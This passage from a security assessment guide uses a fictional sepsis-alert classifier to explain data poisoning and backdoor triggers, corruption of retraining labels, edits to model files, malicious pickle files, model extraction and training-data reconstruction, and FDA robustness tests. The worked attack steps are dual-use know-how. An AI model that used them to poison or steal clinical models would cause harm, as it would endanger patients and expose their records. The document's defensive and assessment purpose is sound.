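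Under these conditions, Park and colleagues prove that linear classifiers with a convex loss, such as the linear SVM and logistic regression, fall short of the best resilience that any linear classifier could achieve. The penalty for a misclassified record keeps growing as the record moves further onto the wrong side, so a few extreme records can outweigh many ordinary ones. Park and colleagues propose a method that counts each misclassified record once, however extreme it is, and also requires the classifier to get the majority of each class right. An assessor can use their assumptions about the attacker even if the manufacturer keeps its ordinary training method. For example, if one hospital supplied 8% of the sepsis records, the assessor can ask what would happen if all of those records were false.

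### How far the claim about 100 to 500 samples applies

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues draw a more alarming conclusion from 41 security studies. They write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, however large the training set is. Most of these attacks are backdoors, which leave a model's behaviour normal unless the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the output the attacker wants.

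The evidence comes from language models, image networks and reinforcement learning agents, and the table that supports the claim includes no small tabular models. Abtahi and colleagues explain the result by noting that large networks pass over the training data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 updates towards the backdoor. This explanation does not apply to logistic regression, where a false record has to outweigh the influence of all the others. The 30 records that reduced the lactate weight to about 0.2 among 2,000 patients would reduce it only to about 0.89 among 200,000.

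A radial-kernel SVM or a forest is harder to judge, because both can learn exceptions that apply only to one kind of patient. The effect of false records therefore depends on how many genuine records lie near them. An attacker might add 20 "no sepsis" records that combine a very high lactate with an improbably low creatinine. Few genuine patients have that combination, so the 20 records could decide the output for it even in a very large training set, and ordinary validation would show nothing unusual. The attacker could later hide the alert for a patient with a very high lactate by falsifying the creatinine. A logistic regression cannot learn this exception, since each of its inputs affects the score independently.

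The attacker would also be easier to notice in a small dataset. For the Sepsis ImmunoScore, 250 false records would have been more than a tenth of the training encounters.

Abtahi and colleagues also describe eight attack scenarios, which they label hypothetical. In one, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months, for a total of $20,000 to $200,000. The visits enter the health records, and the hospital later retrains its models on them. Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent. The scenario fits the fictional device poorly because the paid visitors can report chest pain or breathe quickly but can't easily produce a lactate of 6.

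Abtahi and colleagues' description of who could poison the data applies to models of any size. Laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators can alter records as part of their normal work, without breaking into any system. The researchers estimate, from expert judgement rather than measured cases, that hospitals would often take six to 12 months to notice. They also argue that privacy rules, or institutions' caution about them, discourage the comparisons across patients that could reveal an organised attack.

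### When responses to alerts become labels

Retraining needs new labels, and reviewing charts to produce them is expensive. If a sepsis model is instead retrained with dismissed alerts labeled "no sepsis", anyone who can dismiss an alert can influence the next version without access to the training database.

Suppose the fictional device gives 40 patients a month a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and 22 of them (55%) have sepsis. Staff correctly dismiss the 18 false alerts but also dismiss four of the 22 correct ones, so the labels show sepsis in only 18 of the 40 patients (45%). If this pattern continues and the next version fits the new labels, it will give these patients a probability of about 0.45 and stop alerting for them, including the 22 a month who have sepsis.

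The error can also sustain itself. Once the device stops alerting for these patients, clinicians have no alerts to respond to. If the software treats a missing response as "no sepsis", the next version will learn from data in which none of the 22 had sepsis. Clinicians acting honestly can cause similar errors. A doctor who responds to an alert with early antibiotics may prevent the patient from deteriorating, and a rule that checks only for later deterioration could then record the alert as a false alarm.

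A nurse could gradually corrupt the labels used for retraining by dismissing a few correct alerts each week, and would be hard to distinguish from a busy colleague. To prevent this, the manufacturer can take labels from reviewers who examine the chart without seeing the device's output or the clinician's response. The reviewers should also check a random sample of patients for whom the device gave no alert, because clinicians' feedback on alerts does not cover these patients.

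Before releasing a new version, the manufacturer should run it and the old version on a fixed set of reviewed patients that never receives feedback labels. Overall accuracy is too coarse for this comparison, so the manufacturer should list the patients with confirmed sepsis who got an alert from the old version but not from the new one, sorted by hospital and by how close their scores are to the cut-off.

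### Editing the stored model

An attacker who can write to the released model file does not need to add false patients to the training data. This is easy to see with the fictional device, whose file contains fourteen numbers, but the other two models also contain single values that affect every patient.

| Change to the file | Patients it can affect | Example patient |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: lactate weight from 0.9 to −0.9 | Everyone whose lactate is not average | Score falls from 1.0 to −0.8; alert disappears |
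| SVM: b from −0.2 to −0.5 | Everyone | Score falls from 0.20 to −0.10; alert disappears |
| Forest: one tree always votes "no alert" | Only patients with exactly 50 votes | 57 votes remain; alert stays |
| Forest: cut-off from 50 to 60 votes | Patients with 50 to 59 votes | Alert disappears |

A voting forest withstands changes to individual trees because each tree has one vote. In a forest of 100 trees, an attacker would have to edit 51 to suppress alerts for every patient. This protection disappears if the device averages the trees' probabilities without checking that each is between 0 and 1, because a file can hold any number. A single leaf value of −100 would then lower the average by about 1, which is enough to suppress the alert for every patient who reaches that leaf. The software should therefore reject leaf values outside the valid range and support vectors whose α exceeds C, although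 an attacker could still change the cut-off.

Small edits can be harder to notice than large ones. Changing one leaf in each of nine trees might hide alerts for one narrow group of patients while leaving the device's overall accuracy almost unchanged. Imputation values and the tables for unit conversion and calibration need the same protection as the model, wherever they are stored.

### Model files that run code

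Some altered model files can run an attacker's code as well as supply wrong numbers. Python developers often save trained scikit-learn models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so loading the file amounts to running a program. Someone who replaces the file could use the device's permissions to read patient records, alter other software or open an outside connection.

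The classifier in a malicious pickle file can still work perfectly, so correct predictions are not evidence that the file is safe. scikit-learn's documentation warns users never to load pickle files from untrusted sources, including files loaded with joblib, a related tool that many developers use for larger models. Security researchers have repeatedly found malicious pickle files on public model-sharing sites. A hospital device has no reason to download its model from such a site at run time, but an assessor should ask whether its developers used a downloaded model or preprocessing component at any stage.

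This risk is easy to avoid with small classical models. A plain text file can store fourteen numbers, and a table can store a forest's split values and leaves, so the software that loads them only needs to read numbers, not run code from the file. scikit-learn's documentation also describes ONNX, which represents a model as a set of standard operations, and skops, which lets a developer inspect the types in a file before loading it. These formats reduce the risk of hidden code, but an attacker can still change a weight stored in them.

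scikit-learn does not support loading a model with a different version of the library from the one that saved it. An untested library update could change the scores even if the model file is unchanged, so the manufacturer should lock the library versions along with the model.

### Checks on the file

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing one digit of one weight changes the hash. The device can calculate the hash each time it starts and compare it with the expected one. This comparison doesn't protect the model if the expected hash is stored in the same folder, because an attacker who can replace the model can also replace the hash.

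A digital signature solves this problem with two keys. The manufacturer signs the file with a private key that never leaves its control, and the device checks the signature with a public key that cannot create new ones. Several details decide whether the check works:

- The signature should cover the cut-offs, imputation values, calibration, unit conversions and program code, as well as the model.
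- The device should check the signature before it loads the file, since a malicious pickle file does its damage during loading.
- An old version has a valid signature too, so the device should also check that the version is the one approved for that site.
- A server may run for months without restarting, so a check at start-up alone can miss a later change. The device should repeat it on a schedule.

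An administrator who can replace the checking program or its public key can defeat all these protections, unless the computer's hardware or another system verifies that program. A signature also does not verify how the model was trained, so if poisoned records lowered the lactate weight, the manufacturer will sign the model with the low weight.

Reference cases test the running device as a whole. The manufacturer supplies invented patients with known scores, and the hospital regularly runs them through the device. For the logistic regression, five cases check the entire score formula. The first patient is average on every input, and each of the other four has a different input raised by one SD. The expected scores are −1.0, −0.1, −0.3, −1.8 and −0.5. Any edit that changed the score of a patient with complete data would change at least one of these five.

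The hospital must compare the scores, because all five patients are below the cut-off and many different edits would still give "no alert". Checking the cut-off requires two more patients, one scoring just above it and one just below. Another case should be the example patient without a lactate result. This case should score 0.1, and a lower score would reveal an altered imputation value. Entering the cases through the hospital's usual interface, with creatinine in the laboratory's own unit, also checks the unit conversion.

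Reference cases test random forests and SVMs less completely than logistic regression. A tree with 64 leaves needs at least 64 cases to reach them all, and cases that reach every leaf in one tree may miss leaves in another. In a radial-kernel SVM, an edit to one support vector may not detectably change the output for a case several SDs away. For these models, the hash has to detect changes to individual values, while the reference cases confirm that the device loads and connects the values correctly. Malicious code could also detect a fixed set of cases and return the correct outputs for them, so the manufacturer should keep some of the cases secret and change them from time to time.

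When any check fails, the device should display "No Result" and notify someone, because silently stopping its alerts would create the hazard the check was meant to prevent.

### Checks on the training data

File checks begin after training, so the manufacturer needs a separate record of where the data came from. This provenance log should show, for each training record, the hospital and system that supplied it, when it arrived, who changed it later, and which rule or reviewer produced the label. The manufacturer can also hash the complete dataset at the time of training. The hash lets an investigator establish years later exactly which records were used to train the model, but it cannot show whether the data were true.

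The log also lets the manufacturer retrain the model several times, leaving out one hospital's records each time, and compare the results. If the 30 false records all came from one hospital, leaving that hospital out would raise the lactate weight from about 0.2 to about 0.9. Such a jump identifies which hospital's records to investigate, but it does not prove an attack, since the hospital may treat unusual patients. The comparison works poorly if an attacker spread the false records over many sources.

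Reviewing a random sample of records catches widespread poisoning better than targeted poisoning. If reviewers check 100 of about 2,000 records, they have roughly a 79% chance of including at least one of 30 false ones, but only about a 23% chance of including any of five flipped labels. They should also review the most influential records: those that most affect the fit of a logistic regression, the support vectors with the largest α, and the patients in random forest leaves where changing a few labels would change the vote.

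An automatic alternative is to leave the worst-fitting records out of training. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* reports that one such defence, iTrim, significantly reduced the number of patients who received an unacceptable warfarin dose because of poisoning. But the worst-fitting clinical records include genuine patients with rare presentations. A manufacturer who deletes these records automatically may get a model that fails for those patients even without an attack, so a clinician should review each record before it is removed.

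## Extracting the model or patient records from it

Signatures and hashes reveal changes to a model, but they do not stop anyone from copying it. A locked classifier is an easy target for copying because it always gives the same output for the same input. An attacker can therefore collect outputs over months, from several accounts or from several hospitals that run the same version, and combine them.

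The attacker may not need to invent patients. A doctor who sees the inputs and the probability for each real patient collects the same information during ordinary work, and a limit on queries would not stop this.

### Five patients are enough for a logistic regression

A logistic regression with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so an attacker must find d + 1 unknown numbers. An attacker who sees an exact probability p can convert it back to a score with s = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each score gives one linear equation, so d + 1 patients are enough to find every unknown, provided no patient's equation follows from the others. The fictional device has four inputs, so the attacker needs five patients. The simplest choice is the example patient and four variations.

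| Patient | Displayed probability | Score | Change per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example patient | 0.7311 | 1.0 | |
| Lactate 4.5 instead of 3.5 | 0.8320 | 1.6 | 0.6 per mmol/L |
| Respiratory rate 30 instead of 25 | 0.8455 | 1.7 | 0.14 per breath |
| Systolic pressure 100 instead of 110 | 0.8022 | 1.4 | −0.04 per mmHg |
| Creatinine 2.0 instead of 1.2 | 0.8176 | 1.5 | 0.625 per mg/dL |

Subtracting these contributions from the example patient's score leaves a constant of −0.95, so the attacker has

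s = −0.95 + 0.6 · lactate + 0.14 · rate − 0.04 · pressure + 0.625 · creatinine.

This formula gives the device's score for every patient with complete data. The attacker can use it without knowing the stored means and standard deviations separately. A sixth query that leaves out the lactate returns a score of 0.1, which shows that the device replaces a missing lactate with 2.0.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this attack on logistic regressions for several public datasets, including one on diabetes with eight input variables and one on breast cancer with ten. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The number of patients in the training data did not affect how many queries they needed.

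Rounding the probabilities offers limited protection. If the fictional device displayed whole percentages, the same five patients would give estimates of 0.59, 0.148, −0.039 and 0.652, all within 6% of the true values, and using more patients would reduce the error. Tramèr and colleagues found that, for logistic regressions with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack using only the predicted class.

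If the device shows only "alert" or "no alert", the attacker can look for patients on the boundary. Starting from the example patient, about six queries show that the alert disappears between a lactate of 1.9 and 1.8. The score is zero at each boundary point, which gives one equation, and four suitable points fix the weights relative to one another. The attacker can then predict alerts, with small errors because measurements are recorded in steps, but cannot calculate probabilities. A display with several categories has several boundaries, and if the manufacturer publishes the cut-offs, the attacker can also recover the scale of the scores.

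### Copying an SVM or a forest

The equations for a radial-kernel SVM are much harder to solve, so Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy instead. They sent random inputs to the target, trained their own SVM on the answers, and then sent the inputs their copy was least certain about. After several rounds, the copy closely matched the target. For a single decision tree, they identified each leaf by its confidence value, which is the same for every patient in that leaf. They then varied one input at a time until the value changed, which located a split.

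| Target | What the attacker saw | Queries | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Exact probability | 41 on average | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Class only | 827 on average | Over 99% |
| Radial-kernel SVM | Class only | 2,050 on average | Over 99% |
| Decision tree with 26 leaves | Class and confidence; some inputs left blank | 1,150 | 100% |

The agreement figures cover only the inputs tested, so the copy could still give a different output from the original for a rare kind of patient. The SVM copied this way contains no patient records, because its support vectors are the attacker's own queries.

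A related experiment did recover training records from outputs alone. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a kernel logistic regression, which compares each new input with stored training records, much as a radial-kernel SVM does, but reports probabilities. The model stored 20 images of handwritten digits, and the attack produced recognisable versions of them by solving for the stored values. It used 50,000 equations for 1,490 unknowns and assumed that the attacker knew how many records the model stored. An SVM that displays a precise score might allow a similar attack, but if it had hundreds of support vectors, the attacker would have to recover many more records.

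Tramèr and colleagues did not attack random forests and suspected that forests would be harder to copy. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, copied forests exactly, but their attacker received more than predictions.

### What explanations give away

Khouna and colleagues used counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would alter the output. For the fictional forest, one might read "no alert if lactate were 3.4", which shows where the forest splits on lactate. The attacker starts at the centre of the range of possible inputs, asks for the nearest input with a different output, and divides the range at that point. The attacker then repeats this in each part until no part contains two different outputs.

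Copies of forests that predicted reoffending from five inputs agreed perfectly with the originals. The number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because large forests contain many redundant splits. In the worst case, the attack has to visit every box that the splits create, and four inputs with 50 split values each create almost seven million boxes. The attack also needs software that returns the exact nearest change within any region the attacker specifies. A clinical screen that shows one suggested change per patient discloses far less.

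Clinical products more often display feature contributions, the amounts by which each input raised or lowered the score. With these, an attacker can recover a logistic regression from two patients, rather than the five needed with probabilities alone. Suppose the fictional device shows a lactate contribution of 0.9 for the example patient, whose lactate is 3.5, and 1.8 for a patient with a lactate of 5.0. The weight is then (1.8 − 0.9) / (5.0 − 3.5) = 0.6 per mmol/L, and the contribution must be zero at 2.0, the training mean. The attacker can calculate the weights of the other three inputs in the same way, if the two patients' values for them also differ, and then the constant from either patient's probability.

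Contributions can also disclose a patient's data. Someone allowed to see the score panel but not the laboratory results could work out from a lactate contribution of 0.9 that the lactate was 3.5.

An SVM's or forest's parameters are harder to recover from its contributions, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The contributions still show an attacker which input matters most for a particular patient. If a forest's contributions change when only lactate changes, from 3.4 to 3.5, the forest has a split between those values. A screen that shows only "raised" or "lowered" discloses less, although an attacker who can try many values might find where the label switches.

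### Patients inside the SVM file

A radial-kernel SVM's file stores training patients' data as support vectors, so anyone who ships the file also ships that data. If 600 of the 2,000 training patients became support vectors, every hospital that installs the fictional device would receive four measurements and a diagnosis for each of them. So would anyone who holds a backup and any consultant who tests the file for the manufacturer. Someone who knows a patient's results from one admission could search the file for the same four values and learn how the manufacturer had labelled that patient.

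A manufacturer should therefore control who receives the model file as it would for a table of patient data. Encrypting the file on disk helps against a thief who copies the disk, but the running software must decrypt the support vectors to compare them with each new patient. If a patient whose record is a support vector withdraws permission to use it, deleting it changes the model, so the manufacturer would have to validate and release a new version.

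Trusted research environments have faced a similar problem. They let researchers analyse health records on a secure platform, and staff check every result before it leaves. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reports that these environments had no mature process for checking trained models and relied on manual inspection that was probably inadequate. The paper warns that a model may disclose data even if a checker sees nothing wrong with it. In 2022 the UK project GRAIMATTER drafted recommendations for guarding against the added risks of releasing trained models.

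*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents SACRO-ML, software that runs simulated attacks on a trained model before its release. It also repeats a warning that an attack's average success rate cannot establish the risk to an individual. An attack that identifies 1% of patients with certainty and guesses at random for the rest has an average success rate close to chance.

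For a radial-kernel SVM, the check should begin with opening the model file, because the patient records stored there can be found without a simulated attack. A manufacturer who cannot accept storing these records could use a linear SVM and save only its weights. The manufacturer could also approximate the kernel with a fixed set of random formulas and train a linear model on their results, which again leaves only weights to store. Either option produces a different classifier, which needs its own validation.

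### Rebuilding a forest's training set

A random forest's file may hold thousands of counts, which together restrict what the training set could have been. Suppose three training patients had sepsis, and every tree used all three. One tree shows that two had high lactate and one did not. Another shows that two had low blood pressure and one did not. Two datasets fit:

- two patients with both high lactate and low pressure, and one with neither;
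- one patient with both, one with only high lactate, and one with only low pressure.

If a third tree has a node for patients with both signs and its count is one, only the second dataset remains.

In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) automated this reasoning. They turned the splits and counts into rules and used a program called a constraint solver to search for values that satisfy them. The attacker has white-box access and knows the number of training records. Common software supplies the necessary counts by default. If a file stores proportions and the number of patients in each node, multiplying them gives the counts.

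Bagging, the random resampling that most forests use, makes patient records harder to reconstruct. A count of two might mean two patients or one patient sampled twice, and each tree leaves out about 37% of patients. Ferry and colleagues therefore added an unknown for the number of times each record appears in each tree, and set the solver to favor the most probable combination.

The researchers tested the attack on criminal records, census incomes and credit-card defaults, with 100 people in each training set and 15 to 22 yes-or-no attributes per person. Without bagging, the attack recovered every attribute of every person from the deepest forests, and the search took about two to three minutes on average for forests of 100 unrestricted trees. With bagging, the attack recovered around 90–95% of the data. Recovery came much closer to 100% when the researchers gave the solver the best estimate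 of how often each tree had used each record, so uncertainty about the resampling was the main obstacle.

The 90–95% figure is less alarming than it seems, because random guesses, each matched to the most similar real person, got 74–79% of the attributes right on the same three datasets. The attack still made fewer than half as many errors as these guesses.

It is harder to predict how well the attack would work on a clinical forest trained on 2,000 patients. Without bagging, it reconstructed 1,500 criminal records perfectly in about two hours, and on that dataset the time grew more slowly than the square of the number of records. A few more hours might be enough for 2,000 similar records. With bagging, the solver found no solution in four of five runs for the largest forests trained on the credit data, even though they were trained on only 100 people. Complete recovery from a large bagged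 forest is therefore doubtful with the 2024 method, but solvers improve, and a released file cannot be recalled from everyone who copied it.

For laboratory values, which are numeric rather than yes-or-no, the attack can find only the interval between two split values that contains the measurement. That may be enough to identify the exact value, because in a forest with thousands of split values on four inputs, many intervals contain only one value that a laboratory could report. An attacker who already knows some inputs for every patient, such as age, would also make fewer errors on the rest.

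*TimberStrike* (2025) tests reconstruction on stroke and diabetes records. It attacks federated learning, so its success rates do not transfer to a finished, locked device. It reconstructed categories more easily than numerical measurements, which is consistent with tree splits revealing only the interval a measurement falls in.

The fictional forest could avoid storing the counts because it uses simple voting, so each leaf needs only "alert" or "no alert". Deleting the counts removes the information that Ferry and colleagues' method uses, but the splits remain and still depend on the training patients. Ferry and colleagues left an attack that works without the counts for future work. The information in the counts is harder to remove from a forest that averages probabilities.

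### Noise in place of exact counts

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a released result. The training procedure adds random noise so that including or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 148 when ε is 5.

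In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) attacked forests with noisy leaf counts. Every tree used the full training set, so all the trees had to share one privacy limit, ε. With 10 trees and an ε of 5, the noise changes each count by about 2 on average, and the fictional leaf with 14 sepsis patients out of 20 would usually keep its vote. With an ε of 0.1, the average change is about 100 and the vote is almost random.

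The attack searches for the most likely combination of training set and noise. For the criminal records, with 10 trees of up to five levels, it made these errors:

| ε | Attributes wrong |
|---|---|
| 30 | 5% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| Random guessing, without the forest | 21% |

An ε of 5 therefore gave little protection, although it satisfies the formal definition. According to the paper's abstract, the only forests that fully resisted the attack predicted no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. In the detailed results, however, Gorgé and colleagues also describe a few forests, usually with one tree or 30, that predicted better than this without helping the attacker.

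These forests again had only 100 training records. The noise does not grow with the number of patients, so it would reduce accuracy less in a forest whose leaves each hold hundreds of patients. A manufacturer with a large dataset may therefore get a better compromise between accuracy and privacy, but would have to measure both accuracy and reconstruction on the actual forest, because neither can be predicted from ε.

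### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference has a much narrower goal than full reconstruction. The attacker already has a person's record and tries to learn only whether the model was trained on it. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) studied two possible causes of this leakage, overfitting and influence. An overfitted model fits its training patients much better than new ones, and the attacker looks for that difference.

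A random forest with fully grown trees can clearly reveal whether a patient's record was in its training data. Suppose the training data for a forest of 100 such trees included a sepsis patient with unusual values. About 63 of the trees were trained on samples that included that patient, and each of those trees kept splitting until the patient's leaf contained only sepsis cases. The patient therefore gets at least about 63 votes for an alert. If similar patients outside the training data get about 40, a count of 75 suggests that the patient's record was used in training. Larger leaves weaken this signal because no single patient decides a leaf's vote.

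An attacker can detect very little from a logistic regression with four inputs and 2,000 training patients. Removing the example patient from training would change that patient's predicted probability by roughly 0.001 or less, and the attacker does not know what the probability would otherwise have been. For a radial-kernel SVM, an attacker with the file can search for the person's values among the support vectors. Finding all four almost proves that the person was in the training data. Failing to find them does not rule it out, because training discards the patients who are not support vectors.

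### The warfarin dispute

Model inversion infers an unknown input to a model from the model's output and its other inputs. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied it on models that recommend a dose of warfarin from a patient's genes and medical background. An attacker who knows a patient's background and stable dose can calculate the dose the model would recommend for each possible genotype. The attacker then guesses the genotype whose recommended dose best matches the stable dose, adjusting for how common each genotype is.

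With the fictional logistic regression, a colleague who knows the example patient's respiratory rate, pressure and creatinine can work out the lactate exactly from the device's output. The device displayed 0.731, and only a lactate of 3.5 fits that output.

Fredrikson and colleagues consider it a privacy risk that the dosing model can be used to predict genotypes. Others object that this is ordinary statistical inference. Genes affect the dose a patient needs, so any accurate model of warfarin dosing lets people infer genes from dose, even for patients who contributed no data. The lactate calculation also works for a patient admitted after the model was trained. The computer scientist Frank McSherry distinguishes secrets that people can keep by withholding their data from facts that others can infer without it. By that distinction, much of what inversion reveals is not a leak from the training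 set.

An attacker may try to guess a patient's genotype from the model's output and the patient's other inputs. To measure how much of the attack's success comes from a leak about the training patients, an assessor can also run it on comparable patients outside the training set. If it guesses correctly for 60% of training patients and 58% of the others, only the two-point difference suggests such a leak. The other correct guesses still expose people's genotypes, but changing the training method will not prevent them unless it also makes the model less accurate. Restricting who can see the output together with the other inputs is a more direct remedy.

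The experiments with differential privacy fit this explanation. Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy could prevent the attack, but only at an unacceptable risk of harm to patients from wrong doses. In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, Fredrikson says that an ideal method would make genotypes much harder to guess without raising the risk of adverse health outcomes. The article reports that accuracy "suffered terribly" as the researchers added noise.

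### Privacy matter or safety matter

People disagree about whether a device's safety assessment should cover attacks on confidentiality. Some argue that it should not, because copying a model does not change any patient's result. FDA's exclusion of business and reputational risks from its review fits this view. A manufacturer does not make a device unsafe by publishing the model's weights for transparency.

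Tramèr and colleagues take the other view, describing extraction as a possible step toward evasion and attacks on training data, since white-box access helps with both.

Logistic regression is the easiest model to copy, but its copy helps an attacker least in crafting perturbations. Its weights reveal only how large a change is needed, beyond what any clinician already knows. A copied SVM also reveals the best direction of change for each patient. A random forest's file reveals shared split values, such as the lactate value of 3.45, but an attacker who sees only predictions will have trouble recovering them.

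The second view is the safer basis for an assessment, since nobody can promise that a file installed in many hospitals will stay secret. The assessor should test crafted perturbations with the real parameters whether or not extraction looks easy. The privacy team can then handle the risk that patient records are disclosed, but it should not choose remedies alone, because noise that hides a training patient can move another patient's score across the cut-off. The warfarin experiments showed that a privacy control can itself put patients at risk.

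## Testing the classifier and choosing controls

An assessor who has the classifier's real parameters can measure how many patients' results an attacker could change. The measurement shows which attacks are worth spending money to defend against and which controls would reduce them. It requires a perturbation budget (a limit on how much the attacker can change a patient's input data), test patients whose true diagnoses are known, and at most a few hours of computing.

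### Setting a budget for each input

A budget should start from how much the values vary without an attacker. Cabitza and Ciucci, in their part of *Responsible AI in Healthcare* (2022), distinguish three sources of variation. A patient's body changes over time, two calibrated machines can give different values for the same patient, and people use equipment or record results in different ways, sometimes wrongly.

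FDA's public decision summary on the Sepsis ImmunoScore device, as transcribed by Innolitics, lists an error limit for every input except age. The limits come from published studies and from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the US federal rules for clinical laboratories. The table compares four of these limits with the narrower budget from the earlier examples.

| Input | Earlier budget | ImmunoScore error limit | Example patient at that limit |
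|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.3 mmol/L | 15% | 3.0 instead of 3.5 |
| Respiratory rate | 2 breaths/min | 4 breaths/min | 21 instead of 25 |
| Systolic pressure | 5 mmHg | 15.6 mmHg | 125 instead of 110 |
| Creatinine | 0.1 mg/dL | 10% | 1.1 instead of 1.2 |

Under the earlier budget, the logistic regression's score for the example patient could not fall below 0.28, so the alert could not be removed. With the values in the last column, the score is −0.52 and the alert disappears. An assessor who chooses the budget after seeing the results can therefore obtain either answer. The assessor should write down the budget, its sources and the largest acceptable number of changed results before the first test.

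An invented or swapped value can differ from the true one by more than measurement error. A nurse who doesn't count breaths may write 16 for every patient, and a swapped blood tube can give a patient the lactate result of anyone else on the ward. The assessor should also test a few false values of this kind, chosen by asking staff what they would write down without thinking.

### Running the tests

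The test patients should be ones whose records the manufacturer did not use for training. The assessor first runs their unaltered records through the device, then finds the worst result that the budget allows for each patient. For the logistic regression, this takes one addition per patient. For the other two models, the assessor can score every permitted combination of input values. The wider budget gives the example patient 11 × 9 × 31 × 3 = 9,207 combinations, so 1,000 similar patients need about nine million scores. With 20 inputs, there are too many combinations to score them all, so the assessor needs an exact solver or a certified bound.

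The assessor then runs the same patients' data through the device with a value missing, with a wrong unit and with old data. For the old-data test, the assessor replaces each patient's values with the previous set in the record. Old values can enter a device in normal use. For example, a sample ImmunoScore screen in the decision summary includes a platelet count taken 11 hours before the order.

The next table shows what a report on the logistic regression version might contain. **All its figures are invented.** The test set has 1,000 patients, 200 of them with sepsis. Unaltered, the device alerts for 150 of the 200 and gives false alerts for 100 of the other 800.

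| Test | Sepsis patients who lose their alert (of 150) | Patients without sepsis who gain one (of 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors within the wider budget, average of 1,000 runs | 10 | 28 |
| Worst case, respiratory rate only | 27 | 76 |
| Worst case, all four inputs | 77 | 236 |
| Respiratory rate recorded as 16 for everyone | 60 | 6 |
| Lactate missing | 29 | 26 |
| Creatinine 88 times too high | 0 | 700 |
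| Creatinine 88 times too low | 55 | 0 |
| All values six hours old | 22 | 18 |

Missed and false alerts need separate columns because they harm patients differently and can cancel out in a total. Without a lactate result, this device loses 29 correct alerts and gains 26 false ones, so a hospital that counted only alerts per day might not notice the change. If testers reported only that results changed, the two creatinine errors would look similar, even though one causes far too many alerts and the other causes the device to miss sepsis.

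The worst-case rows give the number of patients for whom a harmful change exists, which is not a prediction of how many would be attacked. Because of sampling error, the true rate could still be about 2% even if none of 150 patients lost an alert, so a manufacturer should not cite a zero in the table as proof of immunity. If there are enough patients, the assessor should also split the results by hospital and patient group, since one ward's patients may cluster just above the cut-off.

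### FDA's tests for sepsis software

FDA's order on the ImmunoScore provides a benchmark because its special controls apply to every device of the same type. They include required non-clinical tests of input precision, the reproducibility of the output when inputs change, the effect of missing inputs, and the monotonicity of risk scores. The decision summary describes how Prenosis carried out these tests.

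To test reproducibility, Prenosis made 1,000 randomly altered versions of each patient's data in its validation study. The area under the ROC curve barely changed, with a median of 0.81 and a range of 0.80 to 0.82 for the middle 95% of simulations. Individual scores varied more. For patients with an average score of about 35 out of 100, the typical standard deviation was 7 points. The cut-off between medium and high risk is 30.6, so ordinary measurement error could move a patient at 35 into a different category. The summary does not report how many patients changed category, which is the figure a security assessor most needs.

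This test can detect a model that is unstable under ordinary measurement error but, like any test with random noise, it largely misses crafted perturbations. Prenosis also tested bias in each of the 22 inputs individually, and the scores stayed close to the originals. Those tests cover a badly calibrated analyser but not an intruder who shifts several inputs together. An assessor can test for such an intruder by reusing the same patients and error limits and replacing the random draw with a search for the worst case.

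In the missing-input analysis, Prenosis removed all ten optional inputs from 305 patients with complete data and had the device estimate them. The risk category stayed the same for 222 patients, rose for seven and fell for 76, including six who fell from high to low. The share of patients in the low category who had sepsis rose from 2.6% to 7.2%.

According to the summary, the device still met its criteria, one of which was that the 95% confidence intervals for the medium and very high categories should not overlap. However, the intervals in the transcribed table overlap (24.0–46.5% for medium and 26.2–87.8% for very high). The very high interval is so wide because it is based on ten patients. The scenario was deliberately extreme, since no patient in the study was missing more than seven inputs.

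Withholding one well-chosen result can cause damage that removing all ten inputs at once does not reveal. Ten optional inputs give 1,024 combinations of present and missing values, so scoring every combination for all 305 patients would take about 312,000 calculations. An assessor could do this and list the patients whose category depends on a single optional test.

"Monotonic" can mean that the outcome becomes more common as the score rises, or that the score rises when an input such as the patient's lactate rises. Prenosis showed the first property, with sepsis increasing from 1% of patients in the lowest of eight score bands to 70% in the highest. This test would expose a model that ranks patients badly, for example after someone reverses an important weight, but it does not show the second property.

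The assessor can check that second property by raising one input in steps for each test patient while holding the others fixed. The logistic regression passes for lactate because its weight on lactate is positive. The radial-kernel SVM fails because its score falls back to −0.2 at extreme values, and a forest can fail over a short interval where a few trees vote the other way. Before the test, clinicians should agree which inputs are dangerous in only one direction. Respiratory rate is not one of them, because a very slow rate is also an emergency.

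### Controls and what gets past them

The FDA groups security controls for medical devices into eight categories: authentication, authorisation, cryptography, integrity, confidentiality, logging, recovery and updates. It describes security as a responsibility that manufacturers share with hospitals, clinicians and patients. For the fictional device, the manufacturer can sign the model file but the hospital owns the interface that converts creatinine values, so every control needs a named owner.

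The table lists controls on the data and the output.

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
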